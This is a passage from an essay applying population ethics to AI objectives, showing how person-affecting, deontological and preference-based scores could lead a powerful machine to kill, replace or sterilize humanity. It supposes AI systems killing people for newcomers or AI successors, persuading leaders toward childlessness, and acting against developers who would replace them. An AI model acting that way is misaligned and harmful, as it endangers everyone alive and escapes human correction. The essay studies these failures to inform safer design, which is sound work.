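McMahan considers human extinction the worst practically possible outcome. He tries to explain why with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill would make everyone alive as well off as they could be, but also infertile. McMahan reasons that if taking the pill would still make things worse, it must be because people who would have had good lives would never exist.

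Roberts agrees with much of this. She thinks merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that a good life benefits the person who lives it. But she denies that McMahan has shown that the loss of never existing counts in the same way as losses to people who do exist. Without that premise, she says, the badness of extinction remains unexplained. She offers no explanation of her own, because she doesn't share the intuition. On restricted neutrality, other things equal, humanity's survival makes the world neither better nor worse.

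McMahan recognizes a dilemma here too. A weak reason to create happy people can't explain why extinction would be so terrible, but a strong one implies that people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

### Amy, Bobby and two levers

Thornley argues that every view on which we may, but needn't, create happy people has an implausible consequence. He divides these views by what they imply when our only options are to create Amy with a wellbeing of 1 or Bobby with a wellbeing of 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views, including Frick's, require us to create Bobby.

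Against narrow views, he adds a third option:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy | 1 | never exists |
| Create Bobby | never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

If it is still permissible to create Amy alone, we are allowed to give her a life at 1 when we could have given her 10 and let Bobby have a good life too. If it is permissible to create both, we are allowed to cut Bobby from 100 to 10 just to add someone with a mediocre life. Otherwise, we must create Bobby alone. But then adding the option to create both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned that there was also cherry.

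We get this last result if we add up losses as Roberts counts them. With all three options open, Amy loses 9 if we create only her, Bobby loses 90 if we create both, and nobody has a loss that counts if we create only Bobby. A defender can say that the third option matters because it shows we could have done more for Amy. Thornley replies that creating Bobby instead does nothing for her. This still seems the least bad of the three consequences, since it never makes us choose a worse life for someone who will exist anyway.

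The case against wide views involves two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at 1. Pulling the right one prevents Bobby, who will otherwise exist at 100. When a rope ties the levers together, we can pull both and get Amy or leave both and get Bobby, so on a wide view pulling both is wrong. Now cut the rope, so that we first decide about Amy and then about Bobby. A defender of a wide view has three choices:

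- Pulling both levers becomes permissible once someone cuts the rope, although Amy and Bobby end up exactly as before.
- It is wrong to pull the left lever, although this gives Amy a good life and leaves us free to create Bobby.
- Once we have created Amy, we must create Bobby too.

The last of these requires us to create a happy person, a requirement the asymmetry was supposed to avoid. It also makes past births strangely relevant. If a friend once decided against having a very happy child, she would now have to avoid having a slightly less happy one. Thornley adds that Frick's Selection Requirement doesn't apply to the second lever, because Amy already exists and the only remaining choice is whether to create Bobby.

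A machine's behavior would depend on whether its designer has it evaluate complete plans or individual actions. If it evaluates complete plans, it will treat the two choices as one plan and, having created Amy, will go on to create Bobby. If it evaluates each action separately, it can create Amy today and prevent Bobby's creation tomorrow without violating its objective.

### When one person becomes two

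In another paper, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley returns to the case of surgeons who move each half of a brain into a different body. If they leave Anna alone, her life will be worth 80. If they split her, her life before the operation will be worth 70, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will have lives worth 100 each. Both will have all her memories and character.

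If Lefty and Righty count as new people, a machine with the asymmetry will give their happiness no weight and will prefer Anna's 80 to her 70. But the split seems much better for Anna. Parfit asked of such cases, "How could a double success be a failure?" If only Lefty had survived, most of us would think that Anna had lived on and gained another 100, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could undo that.

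Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight handles this case but not a similar one. Suppose the split gives Anna 10 beforehand and 60 for each successor. At half weight that comes to 70, less than the 80 she would get without splitting, so the machine refuses. Thornley compares this with a split that gives Lefty 90 and Righty 10. With Lefty alone, Anna would get 100 in all, which is more than 80, and adding Righty shouldn't make things worse for her. Giving both successors 60 is more equal and has a higher total, so it seems better still.

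The remaining possibility is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as if they were both Anna. A machine that adds up their wellbeing should then split everyone into enormous numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living, if that gives a higher total. This is the Repugnant Conclusion again, with successors in place of newcomers. One of the main reasons for accepting the asymmetry was that it avoids conclusions like this, so the argument weakens the case for it. But the argument doesn't refute the asymmetry for people who come into existence in the ordinary way.

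### Asking the machine whether to prevent all births

Suppose we ask a machine whether to prevent a thousand births, where 990 of the lives would be worth 10 each and the other ten −10 each. If we leave aside everyone already alive, the answer depends on how the machine's designers wrote the asymmetry into its objective, though preventing the births scores 0 in every version.

| How the machine counts future people | Score if the births go ahead | Verdict on preventing them |
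|---|---|---|
| Only bad lives count | −100 | Requires |
| Losses count, as Roberts describes | −100 or lower | Requires |
| Good lives can offset bad ones but can't raise the total above 0 | 0 | Is indifferent to |
| Each person's prospects count, but only if they are bad | 0 | Is indifferent to |
| Good lives count at a tenth of their value | +890 | Forbids |

The score in the second row can be lower because happy people also count against the births if they could have been happier. In Thornley's example, a parent can give either twin 100 but must then give the other 99, so one of them will always have a loss of 1 unless the parent has no children. Roberts says her restriction can be relaxed, but a powerful machine could almost always have done a little more for somebody.

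Indifference gives very little protection. Thornley describes a case in which there will be no future generations unless he puts up with the small pain of scratching his finger. If good lives can only offset bad ones, the machine will spare him the pain, and there will be no future generations. The last row avoids this result and fits McMahan's wording, since he allowed that there may be a weak reason to create happy people. But however little weight that reason gets, enough new people will outweigh any loss to people already alive.

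The preferences of living people can break a tie in favour of births, since many of them want children and want humanity to continue. These preferences are a less reliable reason for births when only bad lives count. Suppose eight billion people would each lose 1 if births stopped, and 1% of the 130 million children born each year would have lives at −10. Those lives would add 13 million to the case against births every year, so a machine that plans more than about 615 years ahead would prevent births.

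Frick decides whether people may have children by comparing the tiny chance that any particular possible person will exist and be miserable with the certain and serious burden on would-be parents if nobody were allowed to have children. He would not add up the bad lives. A machine that made this comparison one person at a time would allow births, however far ahead it planned. But if everyone alive became content to be the last generation, there would be no such burden to set against even a small risk of misery.

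## What do person-affecting objectives say about extinction and replacement?

A person-affecting objective treats a massacre of everyone alive very differently from a decision by everyone alive to stop having children. Both would end humanity, but only the massacre would have victims. If people stopped having children, humanity could die out without anyone dying early.

Suppose ten people are alive, all aged 40. Each has a life worth 40 if they live to 80, and a life worth 20 if they die now. A machine could end humanity in three ways:

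- Killing: it kills the ten painlessly and creates nobody.
- Childlessness: it lets the ten live to 80 but sees to it that they have no children.
- Replacement: it kills the ten and creates ten happier beings, whose lives are worth 70 each.

By the deprivation formula, each of the ten loses 20 if killed, or 200 in total, so on most person-affecting views killing them is wrong for their sake. If they have no children, they lose nothing unless they mind, and the children they don't have can't lose anything, so on most of these views childlessness isn't wrong in itself. With replacement, the ten lose the same 200, and the views differ on whether the new beings' happiness can make up for that.

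Much of the disagreement about extinction is over whether it is bad for any reason besides the way it happens. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought killing the last 1% would make a far greater difference than killing the other 99%, because it would also prevent all future generations. Others would also count the loss of art and unfinished science. On most person-affecting views, the last 1% of deaths are no worse than any other 1%. Anti-natalists such as David Benatar would prefer a world without people, but not one brought about by killing.

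### What the living lose

On a person-affecting view, the objection to killing everyone is only as strong as the victims' own stake in living. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death isn't bad for the person who dies can't object to instant, painless killing on these grounds. The objection is also limited on the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad because it deprives people of a good future. In *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), Teruji Thomas imagines that the Earth will be vaporized next year, painlessly killing everyone. We can save humanity for another thousand generations, but only if everyone now alive endures suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. He reasons that if we have no moral reason to ensure that future generations exist, we should accept annihilation.

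Childlessness can also harm the living. The last people might grow old with nobody younger to look after them and lose interest in work that no one would continue. Even Benatar allows that having some children might be justified to spare the final generation such misery. But a capable AI could provide the care itself and might find ways to keep people cheerful.

Pummer denies that the happiness of possible people is a source of moral pressure to avoid extinction, but he doesn't deny that there is such pressure. He asks whether there would be an objection to an act from the point of view of some particular person. If everyone were killed, there would be an objection from the point of view of each of the eight billion people alive. On this test, there is an objection to childlessness only if it is bad for somebody alive.

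Pummer also answers the worry that every future life will contain some suffering, which counts against creating it. He distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. If you could save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing your legs, the loss would permit you to refuse but wouldn't require you to. Similarly, a future person's happiness can permit us to create them despite the suffering in their life, without requiring us to. The happiness of future people can therefore justify letting humanity continue, but it can't make extinction wrong. Pummer's view is about which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are better, so a designer couldn't turn it into a score for outcomes without losing the distinction between requiring and permitting.

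### Thomas's four views

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, develops the asymmetry into exact rules for choosing between two options. He separates the necessary people, who exist under both options, from the contingent people, who exist under only one. Let N be the change in the necessary people's total welfare if we choose one option over the other. Let B be the change in the total welfare of contingent people with bad lives, and G the same for those with good lives. Two of his rules are:

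- Hard: N + (B offset by G)
- Soft: (N + B) offset by G

"Offset" means that G can bring the quantity before it closer to zero but not past it. For example, −200 offset by 700 is 0, not 500. We ought to choose the option if the result is positive and ought not to if it is negative. If the result is zero, we may do either. Good new lives can therefore make up for bad new lives under both rules, but they can make up for harm to people who exist anyway only under the soft rule.

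Both of these rules are narrow, so under either one we may create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100. Thomas also gives wide versions, which pair as many contingent people as possible across the two options and treat differences in their welfare as if the same people had become better or worse off. Unmatched people count against an option if their lives are bad on average. If their lives are good, they can offset other losses under the soft version but make no difference under the hard one.

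The table applies all four views to the ten people. If they have children, they have ten, with lives worth 40 each.

| The machine's choice | Narrow, hard | Narrow, soft | Wide, hard | Wide, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the ten, instead of letting them live without children | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Let them live without children, instead of letting them have ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace them, instead of letting them live without children | −200 | 0 | −200 | 0 |
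| Kill and replace them, instead of letting them have ten children | −200 | 0 | +100 | +100 |

All four views forbid killing and permit childlessness. If raising the children would lower the welfare of each of the ten people by 1, however, the hard views forbid having them. A machine that followed those views would therefore end humanity to spare ten people a slight inconvenience. The soft views still permit having the children, because the 400 units of welfare in their good lives offset the total loss of 10.

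This tolerance is a drawback of the soft views in the replacement case. Thomas points out that they always permit whatever maximizes expected total welfare, and here that means killing the ten.

The last row is more surprising, because the wide views require the machine to kill the ten. They treat the ten new beings as a happier version of the ten children, which is a gain of 300 and outweighs the loss of 200. Wide views are attractive because they explain why Clare should wait before conceiving. Only the narrow, hard view forbids replacement in both rows, and it doesn't require Clare to wait.

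These rules cover only reasons of impartial beneficence. Thomas allows for other reasons, such as the rights of people now alive, but a designer who wanted those rights to protect the ten would have to add them.

### What happens with a third option

With more than two options, pairwise rules can go round in a circle. One simple response is to add up losses as Roberts counts them and choose the option with the smallest total. Thomas rejects this because of an example from Jacob Ross:

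| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Don't create Eve | 10 | never exists |
| Create Eve | 20 | 20 |
| Create Eve and torment Adam | −200 | 100 |

Creating Eve without tormenting Adam is clearly the best option. Eve would then have a welfare of 20, but she could have had 100 if we had tormented Adam, so her loss is 80. If we don't create her, Adam's loss is only 10. Under the rule, we should therefore not create Eve, just because tormenting Adam would have made her happier.

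Thomas instead borrows a voting method from Markus Schulze. We treat the strength of the reason for choosing one option over another like the size of a majority. These reasons can form a chain from one option to another, and a chain is as strong as its weakest reason. One option defeats another if the strongest chain from the second to the first is stronger than the strongest chain from the first to the second. This method gives the right answer about Eve.

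It can also make the narrow, hard view require killing. For example, the machine might be able to create ten servants for the ten people, and then either let both groups live or kill the ten people and give the servants everything.

| Option | Each of the ten | Each servant |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ten alone | 40 | never exists |
| Create the servants, kill nobody | 70 | 10 |
| Create the servants, kill the ten | 20 | 100 |

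If the only alternative to killing the ten is leaving them alone, the view forbids killing with a strength of 200. Adding the middle option, creating the servants and killing nobody, reverses this. The reason to choose the middle option over leaving the ten alone has a strength of 300, because the ten gain 30 each. The reason to choose killing over the middle option has a strength of 400, because the servants now exist either way and their gain of 900 outweighs the ten's loss of 500. This chain of reasons has the strength of its weaker step, 300, which exceeds the direct reason of 200 against killing. Killing therefore defeats both alternatives, and the view requires the machine to kill the ten.

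A defender could use a different voting method or reject pairwise comparison. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek examine Thomas's theory and three others that take this approach to avoiding harm. They find that the theories seem to handle Ross's problem adequately but face other problems that are no less severe. A powerful machine would rarely have only two options, so good behaviour in two-option cases gives little reassurance.

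### Extinction as a risk

Real decisions usually change the probability of extinction. Thomas extends his rules to such decisions by replacing totals with expected totals. In his example, the future will probably contain 10²⁰ flourishing people, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. We could remove either risk, but doing so would make people now alive somewhat worse off.

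If we maximized total welfare, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth more than the wellbeing of everyone alive. None of Thomas's four views has this consequence. The two soft views permit us to remove either the risk of extinction or the risk of the drab future, while the two hard views require us to prevent the drab future. All four rule out doing nothing if the drab future would contain enough people with bad lives. So a machine with a person-affecting objective might make large sacrifices for the far future, but it would make them to prevent misery. Thomas thinks it would be hard to adjust the case so that any of his views required sacrifices to prevent extinction. Thornley, who rejects all person-affecting views, thinks governments and individuals should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

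### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also leaves future generations out of a calculation, although his earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might live in the far future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when launching superintelligent AI would be best for existing people. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day.

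In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of universal death, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

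This holds when x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40 they would otherwise have, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would rise to about 67%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Life expectancy is highest if people wait just under nine years and launch when the risk is 32%. After that, ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety. In more detailed models, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

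He presents this as one perspective, leaves the impersonal one for future work, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire.

Critics have focused on a footnote in which Bostrom suggests that x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a machine could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40, so the same calculation favors using the machine. Most people would find this monstrous. But if you care at all about future generations, it is in one way better than a 97% risk of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children. It would therefore be odd to accept that risk but refuse to use the machine.

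A defender can reply that the sum measures life expectancy and was never a complete guide to action. Choosing victims and killing them may be worse than allowing a technology that might kill. The massacre also leaves 3% of people with everything, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. These are good replies for a person using the model to think, but they don't help if a machine has the sum as its objective, because the sum includes neither consideration.

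The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing rather than what they want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young might accept haste for their parents' sake. Haggstrom replies that he also cares about future generations, and that no opposing wish cancels this concern. He guesses that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this guess, but it is plausible.

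Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. A person-affecting objective that counts only how well people's lives go gives no weight to consent, since a gamble can be good for people who have refused it.

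### How much does the wish for humanity to continue protect?

A preference-based objective could count what Haggstrom wants. Suppose each living person values humanity's continuing as much as h extra years of their own life, and humanity is certain to continue unless the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises the score if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + h) > 40 + h.

| Value of humanity's continuing, in years of one's own life | Highest risk at which launching scores better |
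|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 12,200 | 10% |
| 134,600 | 1% |

The result would barely change if a person cared about humanity's future as much as about the rest of their expected life, because only an enormous concern for humanity could weigh much against the prospect of living 1,400 years.

People who refuse a 1% risk probably do so because they don't think 1,400 years of life would be 35 times as good as 40, not because they value humanity at 134,600 years of their own life. If they thought it only twice as good and had no concern for humanity, they would accept a risk of up to 50%. A concern worth 40 years would lower that to 33%. Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year matters less than the last, and finds that this favours longer waits but doesn't change the general pattern of his results.

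People's wish to improve humanity's chances has more effect when waiting makes the launch safer. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for this could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

It is hard to tell how strongly people want humanity to continue. Governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries, but they spend far more on people alive now. Falling birth rates are weak evidence that people care little about posterity, because someone who doesn't want to raise children may still want there to be people in a thousand years.

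People's wish for humanity to continue gives the machine a reason not to kill everyone and not to let humanity die out through childlessness, though in the second case it could try to persuade people to stop caring whether humanity continues. Whether the wish also gives it a reason not to replace people depends on what they mean by "humanity". Some philosophers include any descendants with a moral status like ours, even if they aren't biological. A machine that used this definition could kill everyone, leave such AIs in their place, and count the wish as satisfied. Most people would probably say this isn't what they wanted, so the machine would have to ask them before choosing a definition.

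### AI successors

On an impersonal view, extinction by AI might be much less bad than extinction by asteroid if the AIs that replaced us had preferences of their own. An asteroid would leave nobody, whereas the AIs might go on to have a vast number of satisfying lives. This argument depends on whether AIs can have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and on whether these AIs would live well. If only feelings matter morally and the AIs had none, their existence would make the outcome no better than extinction by asteroid.

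Extinction and replacement are equally bad for the eight billion people who would die. If new lives can't make up for killing, a person-affecting view therefore counts both outcomes as equally bad, however happy the AIs would be. But because such a view considers only people who already exist, it must also count what they could gain from AI, which leads back to Bostrom's calculation.

This protection against replacement lasts only while the AIs are merely possible. Once they are running and have interests, they exist whether or not the machine kills anyone, so their gains count in full under Thomas's rules, as the servants' gains did. Suppose the machine could kill eight billion people, who would lose 20 each, or 160 billion in total. If a trillion AIs already existed and each would gain 0.2 from the space and energy this freed, they would gain 200 billion in total, and all four of Thomas's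 views would require the killing.

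## Can the objective be repaired, and at what cost?

The trillion AIs at the end of the last section outweighed eight billion people because, under Thomas's rules, enough small gains can outweigh a death. A designer could change how the machine adds up gains, or keep the sum and forbid certain ways of raising it. Fixing the list of people who count at a certain date and continuing to count people's preferences after they die both give the living some protection, but neither stops the machine from killing one person on the list to benefit the others.

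### Giving less weight to the well off

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Example population ethics*, lines up everyone who ever lives from the worst off to the best off and gives each person a little less weight than the one before. If u₁ is the lifetime utility of the worst-off person, the score is

γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1.

A life with utility above zero is worth living. The formula St Jules took from Erik Carlson's work has similar weights, but good lives can raise its score.

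Armstrong says killing people won't help unless the rest of their lives would be bad, because the dead stay in the line. We can test this on the ten people from the last section, whose lives are worth 40 each if the machine spares them and 20 each if it kills them. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Plain sum | Armstrong's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ten alone | 400 | 234 |
| Kill them | 200 | 117 |
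| Kill them and create ten newcomers at 70 | 900 | 260 |
| Kill them and create a thousand newcomers at 37 | 37,200 | 233 |
| Create ten newcomers at 70 and kill nobody | 1,100 | 378 |

Armstrong is right that killing the ten halves the score if no one replaces them, but killing them and creating ten happier newcomers raises it from 234 to 260. As with a plain sum, the ten are in danger only if there isn't room for both them and the newcomers.

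The weights do make replacement harder. People who die earlier get more weight, so the victims' losses count more than the newcomers' lives. Six newcomers with lives worth 40 would make up for killing the ten under a plain sum, but it would take 26 under Armstrong's formula. If the newcomers' lives are worth 37 or less, no number of them is enough under that formula.

This protection depends on γ. At 0.9, the hundredth person in line has a weight of about 0.00003. Suppose the happiest of a hundred people has already had a life worth 50, more than anyone else will ever have, and could expect another 40. Killing her lowers the score by about 0.0012, so the machine could make up for it by improving the worst-off person's life by the same amount. To protect eight billion people, a designer would need a γ extremely close to 1. But even if the eight-billionth person has half the weight of the first,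 and everyone is in the same position as the ten, enough newcomers with lives worth just over 20 would make up for killing everyone.

The formula forbids preventing births if the children would do about as well as the people already alive. With the ten at 40, a child at 40 raises the score. A child at 25 lowers it, because she ranks first and everyone else moves back a place, where their welfare counts for less. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more extreme example in a comment on the post. With γ at 0.99 and one person at 1,000, creating a second person at 1 lowers the score from 990 to about 981.

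Adding ten people at 10 lowers the score more than adding one person at −1. Armstrong accepts this kind of result, called the Sadistic Conclusion, but considers the name unfair, because both additions make the world worse and the formula only ranks one loss as smaller than the other. He doesn't endorse the formula as a whole, and thinks a real theory would be more complicated and would distinguish more sharply between killing people and not creating them.

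*Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers humans and AIs, limits the value of newcomers differently. It weights people by how connected they are to others, and it divides the weight for the connectedness they all have in common roughly equally among them. If ninety strangers join a village of ten, the strangers get about 90% of that common weight. A million strangers would get nearly all of it, but no number could get more than the total, so barely happy newcomers can't add value without limit. However, the villagers lose whatever weight the strangers gain, leaving only their distinctive ties to one another to set them apart. A recluse without such ties would have hardly more weight than a stranger.

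### Ranking not killing above every other aim

A designer who distrusts adding up preferences could have the machine compare plans first by whether they kill anyone, and consider people's preferences only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second. Under this rule, no number of new people the machine could create would make up for a killing.

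But every plan carries some risk of killing someone. Suppose one plan for supplying a city feeds everyone well and has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death, while another leaves everyone hungry but lowers that chance to 0.9 in a billion. The machine would choose the second plan. Two plans will almost never carry exactly the same risk, so people's preferences would almost never affect the machine's choice. Most of us accept small risks of killing someone for minor benefits, as when we drive to a shop for milk although we might kill a pedestrian on the way.

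The distinction between risking a death and killing is reasonable for a driver, who doesn't know whether anyone will step into the road, but it is less useful for a machine that can predict in detail who will die.

The machine could instead ignore risks below some limit. William D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, objects that any limit is arbitrary, and that a limit alone doesn't tell the machine which of two forbidden acts is less bad. If it must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it should choose the thousand deaths. Small risks also add up. A million separate acts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, together have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Mitchell Barrington's list of requirements for a good theory, which include forbidding serious risks whatever the benefits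 and letting benefits justify very small ones. No theory that meets all of these requirements has gained wide acceptance.

The designer must also decide whether the machine should count killings by anyone or only its own. If it ranks plans by how many killings anyone will ever commit, it will prevent births, since people who are never born can't kill or be killed. If it counts only its own killings, it could still sterilize everyone.

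### Duties not to harm

A broader rule would cover other harms as well as killing. Deontological theories hold that we have duties, such as not to kill or lie, that don't depend mainly on the consequences. These theories are popular among philosophers and look safer than theories that tell a machine to maximize something. But D'Alessandro argues that an AI with such duties could still be unsafe, largely because of what the duties imply about having children.

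Many deontologists think that it is wrong to kill one person to save another, but that it may be right to kill one to save a million. On their view, reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for providing benefits, though not infinitely stronger. This view rules out most replacement, especially if the theory includes the asymmetry.

D'Alessandro's argument about children starts from the premise that whoever creates a child helps to cause all the pains and pleasures of the child's life. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms, and in a typical life they aren't. Unlike Benatar's argument, which assumes that most lives are very bad, this one applies to good lives too. If a life contains 70 units of good and 30 of bad, and harms count three times as much as benefits, creating that life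 scores 70 − (3 × 30) = −20.

This gives the machine a reason not to create people, but not yet a reason to stop others from doing so. Most deontologists think each of us must avoid doing wrong ourselves, not that we must minimize the wrongs everyone does. The machine could refuse to help, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that its developers would probably replace a machine that did either. He also thinks the machine might act against us.

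The AI might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies or create digital minds. If its rule is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might kill ten billion people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. Several philosophers defend duties of this form. A designer could instead forbid the AI to commit any wrong, even to avoid committing more wrongs later, but the AI might still consider it permissible to sterilize everyone painlessly.

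The machine might also try persuasion. If it thinks having children is wrong, it will probably prefer that people stop, and few moral theories forbid honest argument. It might have to convince only a few leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. D'Alessandro thinks extinction could be a tragedy even if people chose it after such a campaign, just as suicide under social pressure can be. This danger is harder to remove than extermination, because a designer would have to define where skilful persuasion becomes manipulation.

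Basing the duties on consent doesn't help, because a child can't consent to being born and not creating her violates nobody's rights. Another version, following the philosopher John Taurek, denies that the number of victims matters. If a machine had to let either half or all of humanity die, one way of applying this view would have it toss a weighted coin, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

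D'Alessandro considers counting harms only twice as much as benefits. The life with 70 units of good and 30 of bad would then score +10, so creating it would be permissible. But the closer the two weights are, the more the machine behaves like one that simply adds up good and bad, and the less benefit it needs to justify a killing. He also considers placing strict safety rules above the duties, but doubts the result would be coherent, because the duties might require the machine to promote childlessness while the safety rules forbade it.

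When the risk of catastrophe is large enough, he would put safety ahead of morality, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be nearly certain that a machine has the right moral principles. He doesn't conclude that teaching machines morality is pointless.

### A say over preferences that concern you

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes are compatible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract idea into practice.

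People's better-informed wishes may also conflict. In one version of the proposal, simulated delegates represent everyone and bargain over what the AI should do, on the assumption that it will draw one vote at random and carry it out. This gives minorities influence, but it also lets them make threats. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else tortured, but would settle for everyone else's painless death. For someone in the majority, an ordinary life is worth 100, a painless death 0 and torture −100,000. Without a bargain, that person's delegate expects

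0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100,000 = −901.

A painless death is better than that, so the majority's delegates vote for it, although 99% of people want to live. Putting everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't change this, because torture would score 0, while an ordinary life and a painless death would both score above 0.99.

One proposed remedy is to give each person a say over preferences about them. The machine would ignore a preference about Ana unless it expressed concern for her wellbeing or she approved of counting it. The minority's wish to torture her would no longer count, so the threat would disappear. The machine would also have no reason to kill Ana just because other people hated her.

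This does less to prevent killing as a means to something else. Newcomers who want Ana's land needn't have any preference about Ana. The exception for concern about her wellbeing leaves another gap, because someone who agreed with Metzinger's machine could wish her a painless death for her own sake. Requiring Ana's approval in every case would close that gap, but if she were unconscious, the AI would have to ignore her family's wish to revive her. The AI could instead predict what a better-informed Ana would approve of, but then her protection would depend on that prediction.

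The rule also needs a separate provision for people who don't exist yet. If a possible child had to approve of her parents' wish to have her, the machine could never count that wish, because she can't give approval before she exists. If she has no say until she exists, the rule does nothing to prevent childlessness.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. He relies on theorems from population ethics. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns worlds like these:

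1. Ten people have lives worth 100 each.
2. The same ten have lives worth 101, and 990 others have lives worth 1.
3. A thousand people have lives worth 2.
4. A thousand people have lives worth 3.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, because the ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems no worse than world 2, because it has the same total and no inequality. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off. Together, these judgments imply that world 4 is better than world 1. Yet people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion may well judge world 1 to be at least as good as world 4, and no complete ranking can respect that judgment and the other three.

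Learning values from people doesn't remove the conflict, because people may give circular answers when they compare the worlds in pairs. Eckersley adds that this method may favour a person-affecting view, since only existing people supply the preferences.

He suggests letting the machine leave some pairs unranked. In the example, it must leave at least two of the four pairs unranked. If it left only worlds 1 and 4 unranked, the other three judgments would still imply that world 4 is better than world 1.

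The machine could instead give each judgment a probability. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of contradicting them must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of n judgments, that minimum is 1/n.

Neither approach by itself forbids killing. If the machine can't rank killing and replacing the ten against leaving them alone, it needs a rule for what to do next. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, choosing at random, asking people and looking for a clearly better option. Doing nothing would spare the ten, but choosing at random between the two options would kill them half the time.

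A machine that assigns each option a probability of being best could take the most likely one if it led the next by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the required margin were 50 percentage points, a machine that was 70% sure that replacement was better would have to ask, because 70% is only 40 points more than 30%. It wouldn't have to ask if it were 80% sure.

Eckersley's rule is safer than maximizing expected value. In the earlier case of a machine that was unsure whom to count, a probability of just over three in a million was enough to make it kill ten people and create a million newcomers. Under Eckersley's rule the machine would spare them, because its choice depends on how likely replacement is to be better, not on how much better it might be. But the machine would often need supervision, which may not be available in an emergency. Leaving births unranked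 would give it no reason to prevent them, but also no reason to prevent humanity from dying out through childlessness.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. He gives no proof, and the claim about uncertain agents is doubtful because an agent unsure which of ten goals is right might still seek enough power to achieve whichever one it eventually chooses.

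### Norms for a particular job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an AI to standards for its job instead of asking it to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit that it may not know what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm other people. The assistant should also let the user's values change without manipulating them.

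Norms like these block killing and replacement by removing the machine's reason to do either. An assistant that isn't trying to raise the world's total satisfaction gains nothing by replacing Ana with someone easier to please.

But a similar incentive can return on a smaller scale. If an assistant gets a score for each task and maximizes the total, it has a reason to persuade Ana to give it easier tasks. Building on Thornley's work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only when they involve the same tasks at the same times. It would then try to do each task well but have no preference about which tasks it got. They say it is still unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

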